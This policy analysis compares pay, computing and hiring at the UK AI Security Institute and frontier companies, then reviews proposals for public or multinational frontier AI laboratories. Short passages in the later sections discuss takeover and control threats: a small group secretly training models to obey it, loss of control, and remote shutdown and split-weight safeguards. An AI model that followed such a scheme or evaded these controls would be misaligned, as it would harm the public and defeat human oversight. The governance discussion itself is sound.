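### Salary and shares

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, has hired from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for technical staff, lists pay of up to £145,000. AISI also pays a 28.97% pension contribution, but only on the base salary, which is £74,605 at the top pay level.

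Business Insider (2025) found an average base salary of about $292,000 for 29 technical employees listed in OpenAI's applications for US work visas. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. The table compares annual pay at the two employers in US dollars.

| | AISI, highest technical level | OpenAI, average |
|---|---|---|
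| Salary | 195,000 | 292,000 |
| Employer's pension contribution | 29,000 | Not included |
| Shares | None | 1,500,000 |
| Total | 224,000 | 1,792,000 |

OpenAI's average salary is 1.5 times AISI's highest, but its average total pay is eight times as high. Nearly all the gap comes from shares, which a government body can't offer. The comparison is rough because the share figure covers all of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees, and a few very large awards probably raise the average. The most sought-after researchers get far more. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

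Shares can also rise in value. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*. At that price, shares worth $100,000 in early 2023 would be worth $22.5 million, before dilution from new shares. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest. Gains like these make leaving a company expensive, but they also make some researchers rich enough to live on a public salary.

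Paying 200 researchers OpenAI's average pay would cost about $360 million a year, a little more than the $300 million it would cost to rent the computing time promised to EFAI. A government that can afford the computing time could probably afford the researchers too, but ministers would have to defend paying each of them several times as much as the prime minister.

### Computing power, publishing and place

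Researchers also care about how much computing power they can use. With 200 researchers, EFAI would have about 57 chips for each, equal to roughly 140 Nvidia H100s if each chip were 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing power for research and training was almost 220 H100-equivalents per employee, and more per researcher. A small public laboratory could therefore offer each researcher a useful amount, though less than OpenAI does.

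Some scientists will accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers each biologist had received and found that employers who let them take part in open science tended to offer lower pay. A public AI laboratory might benefit from this as companies become more secretive. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months. But a public laboratory that worked on dangerous abilities would also have to keep some of its work secret. AISI, for example, publishes research but shares much of its work only with certain companies and government agencies.

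Residence and nationality rules limit the choice further. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page says it can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Only some posts need national security vetting, but the two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. One post researching chemical and biological risks required the highest level, which is "largely restricted to UK nationals", according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*. An engineer arriving from California could start on other work at once but might have to wait years for a post like that.

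### Where AI researchers go

Companies have hired a growing share of new AI researchers for two decades. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that 21% of new AI PhD graduates from American universities went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% did in 2020. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* puts the industry share at 40.9% in 2011 and 70.7% in 2022, while the share taking academic jobs fell from 41.6% to 20.0%. Governments hired under 2% of new AI PhD graduates in 2021.

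The Stanford figures come from an annual survey in which computing departments in the United States and Canada report their graduates' first jobs. They therefore exclude later job changes, graduates in other countries, and the many engineers at AI companies who have no doctorate in AI. They also cannot show whether graduates turned down public jobs or governments had few to offer.

Experienced academics have left for industry too. Ahmed and colleagues found that companies' hiring of AI professors had increased eightfold since 2006. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) tracked researchers' moves using the employers named on their papers. Researchers were more likely to move to industry if they worked on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, or if other scientists often cited their work. This method misses people who stop publishing,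 so it probably undercounts moves to secretive companies.

These departures also affected students. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Gofman and Jin used LinkedIn profiles to identify AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Students at those universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the students had learned less about AI. A public laboratory that hired professors away from universities could do similar damage, unless it let them keep teaching.

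Among countries, the United States still attracts the most leading researchers, but its share has fallen. The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and counted the country of their first degree as their country of origin. The table shows its results for roughly the top fifth of the field.

| | United States | China |
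|---|---|---|
| First degree, 2019 | 20% | 29% |
| First degree, 2022 | 18% | 47% |
| Place of work, 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| Place of work, 2022 | 42% | 28% |

One conference in a single year is a narrow sample, and it will include few researchers from companies that publish little. China's gain seems to come mostly from keeping more of its graduates, since few Chinese researchers already in America have gone back. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still worked at American institutions.

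US security clearances generally require citizenship, so a fully classified public project would have to do without many of the country's best AI researchers, whom companies could still employ. In 2022, researchers with undergraduate degrees from China made up 38% of MacroPolo's sample of top AI researchers at American institutions, about as many as those with American undergraduate degrees.

### How the UK AI Security Institute hired

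The AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a government can recruit from frontier companies at a fraction of their pay. The institute began in 2023 and reported in its *Third progress report* that it had hired 23 researchers since October of that year, along with leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. It had over 30 technical staff by May 2024 and later reported more than 100, not counting policy and operations staff. The Star puts the entire workforce at only about 100 in May 2026, which conflicts with the institute's figure.

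The institute paid more than ordinary civil service rates by adding a "technical talent allowance" to each salary. Its technical posts are also outside the pay framework the government uses for other digital jobs.

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
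| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance is nearly half of the salary. The maximum salary has not kept up with the market. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, an AISI advertisement from 2025, has the same £145,000 maximum, with a base salary of £68,770. AISI has since raised the base and cut the allowance by the same amount, so someone at the top level gains only about £1,700 a year in pension contributions.

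Other British public bodies set their own pay limits. In July 2026 the government offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote the use of AI across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). That is more than AISI pays any researcher outside its senior leadership. In October the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post closer to the work of a public frontier laboratory. The advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, offers £96,000 to £115,000, less than AISI would pay at either of its top two levels.

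The Star reports that many AISI employees gave up multimillion-dollar packages, but doesn't give a number. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined in 2024 and gave two main reasons in *Why I joined AISI*. First, he thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks. Second, he expected to have more influence where few senior researchers worked alongside policymakers. He was also uneasy that safety work inside companies could speed up AI development.

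AISI can offer things that a company's safety team can't, such as direct access to ministers and early access to unreleased models from several competing developers. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public. It also has enough money to use this access. The Star reports £360 million of government backing for AISI, against about $10 million in 2026 for its American counterpart.

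A public laboratory that built frontier models would find it harder to make the same offer. Companies let AISI test their models because it does not compete with them, and they would have little reason to show unreleased models to a rival. People who left a company because they feared it was speeding up AI might not want to help a government speed it up. The laboratory could still appeal to researchers who want AI to be open or independent of foreign companies, but AISI's hiring is weak evidence of how many such researchers there are.

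Irving's later experience is more encouraging. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that when he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company. He now calls this "a bad take" and sees much more room for independent research. He still thinks companies are the easiest place for work that needs very large-scale training or full access to the inner workings of the most capable models. A public frontier laboratory would have to do this kind of work.

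### How long people stay

AISI does not appear to publish figures on how long its staff stay. One advertisement, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, asked applicants to commit to at least 24 months and four days a week. Some employees describe their time there as a government "tour of duty". Irving left after about two years to return to the San Francisco area for family reasons and start a non-profit. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, left the civil service in 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

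AISI's leadership has changed often. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved to a more senior post in the department that houses AISI, and Adam Beaumont from the intelligence agency GCHQ replaced him as interim director (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026 (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). A month later Jade Leung, the chief technology officer and a former OpenAI team leader, became vice-chair and took on a second job advising the government's AI Taskforce (the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Ilott and Leung both stayed in government, so it kept their knowledge.

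Short stays are common in AI companies too. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers online, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Anthropic kept a larger share of its recruits than OpenAI although both paid very well, which suggests that pay isn't the only reason people stay.

Turnover would hurt a laboratory that trains large models more than one that runs many short tests, because when researchers leave during a long project, the team loses knowledge of why it chose its data and settings. A laboratory with 100 researchers must replace 50 a year if they stay two years on average, but only 25 if they stay four.

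Public bodies can also lose people to the companies they work with. In September 2026 Matt Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA, a British public research agency, over a role at Anthropic. The chair of a parliamentary committee said questions remained about conflicts of interest (Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026)). Rules that make people wait before taking such jobs would reduce these conflicts but might discourage them from entering government.

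### What the United States can pay

The pay scale for most American civil servants stops at $197,200 in 2026. AISI's maximum is almost the same, so Britain did not attract its researchers by paying more than the United States could. AISI's American counterpart could employ 50 people at this limit if it spent its entire $10 million on them, leaving nothing for computers or offices.

US agencies can seek permission to pay up to $253,100 for posts that need exceptional expertise, or more if the president approves, but the law allows only 800 such posts across the government. NIH uses a separate law to pay some scientists above the normal limit. DARPA, the military research agency, can hire experts for fixed terms without the usual procedures. Universities can also lend staff to an agency while continuing to employ them.

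Special hiring programmes have brought people in quickly, but they depend on who is in power. The Biden administration recruited more than 200 AI specialists after an executive order in 2023. Recent recruits were usually on probation, which put them at risk when the Trump administration began dismissing probationary staff in early 2025. In December 2025, that administration launched the US Tech Force to hire about 1,000 technologists for two years at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000.

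A contractor has much more freedom to set pay than a government agency. Universities and companies run most of the Department of Energy's laboratories, so the scientists there are not civil servants. In 2025, the government would generally reimburse up to $671,000 in pay per employee on cost-plus contracts, and agencies could make exceptions for scientists and engineers. That is more than three times the civil service limit, though far below average pay at OpenAI including shares. A public AI laboratory run by a contractor could compete on salary, leaving shares as the main difference in pay.

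### When AI does part of the research

Until recently, two equally skilled researchers with similar numbers of chips could expect to do about the same amount of work. That is changing as companies use AI agents, models that work through a task by themselves, to do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of the time at programming the systems that run finished models.

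Suppose a researcher has 100 hours of such tasks, and that explaining them to an agent and checking the results takes 20 hours, a figure invented for this example. If the October agent completes 46% of the work, the researcher spends 54 hours on the rest, for a total of 74. If the March agent completes 23%, the total is 97. The researcher with the October agent would therefore get about 31% more done, or 13% more if only half of the job consisted of such tasks. The example leaves out experiments that people would never have had time for without agents.

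A public laboratory would be in the position of the second researcher if it could use only released models while a company used a stronger, unreleased one. It would also have to pay for the agents. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the median OpenAI researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 by the time of the November report. Some researchers used up to $23,000 a day. At $2,400 a day, the total over 250 working days is $600,000, more than two and a half times the value of AISI's best technical package.

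These are the prices that customers pay, and OpenAI can run its own models for less. Mink argues in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern* that early access and large budgets for running agents could give frontier companies an advantage, though its size is hard to measure. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, but heavy use doesn't prove that research is going faster.

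Researchers' own impressions are also unreliable. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks. The 16 programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason for caution about surveys of AI users.

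Automation could instead help a public laboratory by reducing the number of people with scarce skills it needs. The 79% success rate at checking training runs supports this, because few people outside the leading companies can keep a large run stable. A laboratory with 50 good researchers and capable agents might do work that once needed several hundred people. It would have to match company pay for fewer people and could offer each of them more.

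The evidence does not yet show that AI agents can replace experienced researchers. OpenAI's overall figure covers tasks of a few hours, while deciding what to train and which early results to trust can take months. OpenAI also says that humans are still central to AI development. It gets to use its own agents first, so if they could already replace experienced researchers, it should have been among the first to stop competing to hire them. No public laboratory has yet tested how well a small team with the best agents can train a frontier model.

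Access to AI models is another obstacle. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models, so a public laboratory would need a special agreement or would have to use openly available models. It could run those on its own chips, but agents for 200 researchers, at $2,400 a day each, would use about $120 million worth of AI a year, or two-fifths of the rental value of EFAI's promised computing time. Chips running agents would also be unavailable for training.

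## Proposals to put frontier AI in one public body

Most proposals for a public frontier laboratory accept that it would start with fewer chips and lower pay than the leading companies. They differ in what they would do about those companies. Some would set up a laboratory to compete with them, as seven countries are now doing on a small scale with the European Future AI Initiative. Others would have governments form a partnership with the companies, and the most radical would use the law to absorb or replace them.

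### A European laboratory that competes with the companies

In 2024 Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *CERN for AI*. It puts the cost of a competitive European laboratory at €31.5 billion over three years and recommends a budget of €30–35 billion.

| Item | Cost over three years (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units at €65,000 each | 13.0 |
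| Connections between the chips | 5.0 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment for 470 megawatts | 6.5 |
| 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
| Electricity | 1.5 |
| Other operations | 1.0 |

The electricity figure looks too high, since 470 megawatts for three years at the assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about €0.9 billion. But hardware and buildings make up more than three-quarters of the total, so any error here has little effect on it. The average pay is about two and a half times the best technical package at the UK AI Security Institute, and about a third of OpenAI's average including shares.

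Europe did not build the machine. If it had done so on time, the machine would have been large enough to match OpenAI's computing power for research and training. Each unit has two chips, and if each chip equals 2.5 Nvidia H100s, the laboratory would have had 1 million H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 870,000 OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's research computing triples every year, it will reach 7.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and the same machine would then have 13% as much. If newer chips gave 30% more computing power per euro each year, the same budget would buy 22% as much.

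Juijn and colleagues did not expect the laboratory to beat American companies by using the same approach, because the companies have more experience, years of secret research and better infrastructure. They recommended three to ten research programmes on neglected ways to make AI trustworthy, such as building systems with a mathematical proof that they cannot act outside set limits.

In January 2025, the think tank Centre for Future Generations added a plan for the organisation, *Building CERN for AI*. Teams at universities and companies would do the open research, and programme directors would have wide freedom to choose and pay them. The laboratory's own staff would do work that needs secrecy or long collaboration, such as training large models. Programmes would end after five to seven years. According to the plan, the laboratory could justify its cost even if only a tenth of them met their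 goals.

National governments would control the board and set strategy, while the laboratory's leaders would make daily decisions. Companies could contribute money, license models and give advice, but not vote. The founders would include Britain, Switzerland and Canada as well as EU countries.

This design avoids part of what slowed ITER, the fusion reactor in France. ITER's members divided one machine among their industries, so a faulty part from one supplier could delay the whole project. An AI laboratory with its own chips could drop a failed programme and continue with the rest. The plan does spread the open programmes across Europe so that more countries benefit. This concession to national interests should do less harm than dividing up a single machine, although governments could still press for projects that help their own firms.

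The plan's weaker point is hiring. The Centre for Future Generations recommends a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that does research with companies and can set its own pay. EuroHPC, the European supercomputing programme, has this legal form and began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it chose restrictive hiring rules, and according to the EU's auditors it recruited only 21 more people in 2023, bringing its staff to 36. It blamed a shortage of specialists and of administrators to handle recruitment. The AI laboratory would need more than 80 times as many staff.

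### A joint project for mid-sized economies

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, including the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, propose a wider partnership of countries that are strong in AI research but cannot afford a frontier programme alone. The members would train models near the frontier and share the rights to use them, so that they depend less on the United States and China.

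The plan sets no budget. It projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These projections may be too low. According to a note in the plan, Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, while the plan projects $1.1 billion for that year.

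The partnership would get its computing power from public supercomputers and Europe's planned gigafactories, which the researchers expected by 2027. But bidding for the gigafactories opened only in July 2026, and their operators will need paying customers. Renting from American suppliers would be quicker, but the researchers would accept this only at first, because a foreign government could cut off access.

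They are more hopeful about recruiting staff. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and the partnership could "call home" many of them with good salaries and an attractive mission. The figure is weak evidence of how many would move. It includes people who left their home countries long ago, and it is based on citations, which favor long academic careers over recent experience with large training runs.

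Most of the staff would work at a few core sites. Governments would oversee appointed leaders, who could act without every member's agreement. The Human Genome Project is an encouraging precedent, since laboratories with different funders reorganised their work within months. But NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for most of its human sequencing, so the other funders had to follow. A partnership of roughly equal members would have no dominant funders.

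The researchers think the partnership could be worthwhile without leading the field. A model somewhat behind the best would still give its members secure access and a stronger position in negotiations over AI rules. So the partnership could succeed without matching the companies' budgets, though its models would have to stay close enough to the best for people to want to use them.

### A partnership that includes the companies

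Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint project between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. Belfield models it on the F-35 fighter jet programme, which Lockheed Martin leads. Allied governments helped pay for the jet's development, and each country's access to the technology depends partly on how much it paid.

Governments would start with a pilot project to train a frontier model on the next generation of AI chips. They would order the chips in advance, because other buyers would already have claimed the current generation. If the pilot went well, they would buy the following generation and repeat the process every one or two years. Belfield compares this with CERN, whose members approved one accelerator at a time. By 2030 the cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which governments, companies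 and investors would share.

The US government would make the decisions. Its allies could object or leave, but would probably have no formal vote. The main computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Companies would supply most of the expertise and could profit from the results, so their engineers would not have to become civil servants.

This plan comes closest to the conditions in which public projects did well. One government could settle disputes, the design could change with each new round of chips, and the project would use its rivals' staff instead of bidding against those rivals for talent. But the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns, as Belfield acknowledges. With a single lead contractor, the government could become as dependent on one AI company as NASA is on SpaceX for astronaut flights.

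If the project succeeded, the companies' separate frontier programmes would eventually join it. Chip makers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the project, and companies could buy them once it had moved on to the next generation. Belfield stresses that this would not ban anyone from training a model. But a company without the newest chips would struggle to stay at the frontier, so the partnership could become a monopoly even if no law made it one.

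### Replacing the companies

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as the most capable people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the recommendation and argue against it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

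The Commission specifically asked Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI equipment the top priority rating for defence orders. These requests were milder than the secret government monopoly the programme's name suggests, and by themselves would not have stopped companies from competing with the programme or with one another.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a true monopoly and includes a draft treaty. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies could prepare for very advanced AI. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. Member countries would ban training runs above 10^27 operations unless the project approved them. The project would then hire one or more companies to develop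 AGI.

The United States would have 52% of the votes. Eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15%, and the rest would go to later members and other countries that followed the rules. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model or choosing the contractor, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block a major decision, but would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

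Each founder could also shut down the project's data centres remotely and would hold only part of the encrypted model. The author tentatively favoured such a project when writing the plan but has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI do what people intend.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to reduce the danger if the United States centralises development, without taking a position on whether it should. Its recommendations include a board of technical experts with legal authority to stop a training run, a protected way for staff to dispute a decision, and a separation between the people who estimate risks and those who manage them. NASA kept an unrealistic official date for its lunar living module despite its own analyses, which shows why the board would need real authority.

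### What the law could and could not move

Chips would be the easiest resource to obtain by law. The Defense Production Act lets the US president put government orders first and, in some conditions, control the distribution of scarce goods. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a project could use these powers to take so many chips that nobody else could do a frontier training run. The government would not have to nationalise any company. But lawyers dispute how far the powers go, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Belfield reads the Act more narrowly, as a way to get government orders filled first. Congress also has to renew the Act's main powers periodically.

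Taking a finished model would be harder for legal reasons. Its weights, the main parameters set during training, fit on ordinary storage drives and would be physically easy to move. But in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Congress could authorize taking the weights, but the Constitution requires fair compensation for private property. Belfield expects that buying the companies outright would cost trillions of dollars.

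Patent law would not help much. The First World War law that Moderna cited in its vaccine dispute lets the government use a patented invention and pay for it afterwards, but AI developers keep most of their important methods as trade secrets. Export controls could stop model weights from leaving the country, but would not give a public laboratory access to them. Models also become outdated quickly, so the project would need the people who could build the next one.

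The government could not simply order those people to come. The Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts from the orders that companies must accept, and the Constitution forbids forced labour except as punishment for a crime. Congress could bring back the draft, which the Manhattan Project used to keep young scientists in its laboratories, but drafted researchers might not do good work. Many leading researchers are foreign citizens who could leave the country.

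A public monopoly on frontier AI would give the government some influence over researchers. If no American company could train frontier models, a researcher who wanted to train them without moving abroad would have to join the public project, much as particle physicists go to CERN. But researchers would lose much of the value of their company shares, and some would prefer to start a business with smaller models.

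American law could not stop a laboratory in China, although export controls can limit the chips it buys and a treaty can bind the countries that sign it. Forethought's proposal would offer other countries a share of the profits if they stayed out of the race and exclude them from AI trade if they did not. A government that expected its security to depend on AGI might refuse anyway. European governments would have even less power than the United States, because they could take over data centres on their own territory but not staff or models in California.

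### Arguments for a single project

Companies that fear losing to one another may release models before testing them properly. A single project would remove that pressure among Western companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this argument but suggests the benefit could be small. Teams within one project may race each other too, and regulators could slow down several companies at once. Competition can also improve safety if companies look for faults in one another's products or customers choose the safer model.

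The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. With a larger lead, the United States could pause for tests before China caught up. Suppose it leads by nine months and pooling its chips adds another twelve, about what Berg and Ho estimate, for a total of 21. If bureaucracy delays the project by four months and China gains eight by merging its own laboratories, the lead falls back to nine. All these numbers except the gain from pooling are invented, but they illustrate how a faster project could leave the United States no better off.

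Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If they are right, a Manhattan-style programme could provoke the race its supporters want to win. But outsiders cannot easily check what Chinese laboratories plan to do, and if the assessment is wrong, the United States could lose its lead by waiting.

Security is a stronger argument for a single project, which would have fewer systems to protect and more help from intelligence agencies. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of a training run without paying for it. RAND, an American think tank, describes five levels of protection against such theft. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, but Belfield reported in September 2024 that no AI company had reached it.

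A single public body would also attract more determined attacks, as Forethought points out, and if it grew larger than the companies combined, it could have more staff and buildings to protect. The government could instead give several companies the same help with security. Strict security would also make recruitment harder. Belfield describes windowless rooms, limits on foreign travel and intrusive questions about employees' private lives, and expects such measures to slow the research.

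Supporters also want elected governments, rather than a few executives, to make decisions that could affect everyone. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's own judgement, and Belfield assumes that allies could restrain the project even though the United States would make the decisions.

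### Arguments against it

A government with the only frontier models could misuse them. Forethought warns that a small group might use the models to seize power, or secretly train them to obey it, and that few outside experts would be able to expose the scheme. Forethought is very uncertain about the overall effect of a single project, but thinks it would probably do more harm than good because of this risk.

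Governments could reduce the danger of concentrated power by letting several companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by limiting what the project may do. However, a government could later abandon those rules more easily than it could remove independent companies. Belfield argues that power is already concentrated, because only four or five companies and their partners can afford frontier training. That is true, but customers and researchers who object to one of those companies can go to another.

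Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare the dangers of a US national project with those of lightly regulated private development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. They judge that a national project would lower the risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists from high to low, but raise the risks of war and of permanent authoritarian rule from medium to high. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. These ratings are judgments, but they suggest that even people who are very worried about AI may see little safety benefit in a government monopoly.

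A single project might also commit everyone to the wrong approach. Operation Warp Speed backed six Covid-19 vaccines, and two never won US approval. One organisation can test several ideas in parallel, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium and plutonium, but only if its leaders keep paying for work they doubt. NIH refused to fund Craig Venter's first bacterial genome because it thought his method would fail. He succeeded because he had money from elsewhere, which a researcher under a monopoly might not have.

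The project would also lack the kind of competition that helped speed up the Human Genome Project. A foreign rival could partly replace it, as fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project. But rivals learn less from each other when they work in secret. Celera's fruit fly genome gave the public laboratories evidence about Celera's method, while the scientists at Los Alamos did not know how far Germany had got. Some supporters of a single project would welcome the slower progress that less competition could bring, because they want more time for safety work.

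### Why critics expect a public laboratory to trail

A new laboratory that leaves companies free to compete will probably stay behind them, because it has to find a site, staff and chips while they keep improving their models. Even Juijn and colleagues advise against a direct contest. The LessWrong essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a new laboratory is the only politically realistic version. If so, the version that governments can most easily agree on may also be the least likely to lead the field.

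*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* says that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the frontier with less money than the leaders. This is a good reason to think a skilled public laboratory could build useful models. But the paper also warns that catching up will become harder if the leading companies use AI to speed up their research. The partnership it proposes would face this problem until it caught up.

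Limits on the companies could help the laboratory catch up. Forethought's proposed treaty would limit them by banning large training runs in the countries that signed it, and Belfield's proposed chip sales would limit them through the market. Barnett and Scher prefer an international halt to all frontier development until researchers can show that it is safe to continue, and want governments to prepare by building the means to monitor chips. A halt would free a public laboratory from having to keep up with rivals, but would also prevent it from training frontier models.

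### Useful work without a lead

A public body could instead study how to make AI safe. The Centre for Future Generations would reserve at least a quarter of its laboratory's resources for basic research, such as tracing how a model reaches its answers. That is almost €8 billion of a €31.5 billion budget over three years, nearly 20 times the £360 million of government backing for the UK AI Security Institute. Much of this research could use models that companies release for anyone to download. Juijn and colleagues suggest that, if such models stay near the frontier, the laboratory could rely on them more and train fewer from scratch. The best models might behave differently, so researchers would sometimes need access to those too.

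A public body could also test AI models without a lead over private companies, but it would need their trust. Juijn and colleagues propose a unit to collect reports of AI incidents and assess dangerous abilities. It would be independent of regulators so that companies would be less afraid to share information, but it would sit inside a laboratory that trains its own models, which could make companies reluctant again. A separate institute, like the British one, would avoid this conflict.

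Shared data could help many developers at once. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of a European collection of anonymous health records, and the multinational plan would pool the cost of having experts label training data. ERA5, the free record of past weather, shows how valuable such data can be, but also that companies may benefit first. A government could charge them for access, although that would slow some of the researchers it wanted to help.

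Governments can also buy AI services and attach conditions, such as independent safety tests, a maximum price or guaranteed access in an emergency. The vaccine contracts suggest they should do this early, while a supplier still needs their money. The largest AI companies have many other customers, so a government would have more influence over a smaller developer, or over a large one that wanted something else from it, such as land or electricity for a data centre.

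A contract gives less protection if another government can stop the supplier from honouring it. Belfield's project would deal with this by sending copies of its models to licensed organisations in member countries. A European government could ask an American company to do the same, though the company might refuse for fear of theft, and the US government might have to approve the export. But a model already running on European machines would be much harder to switch off from abroad.
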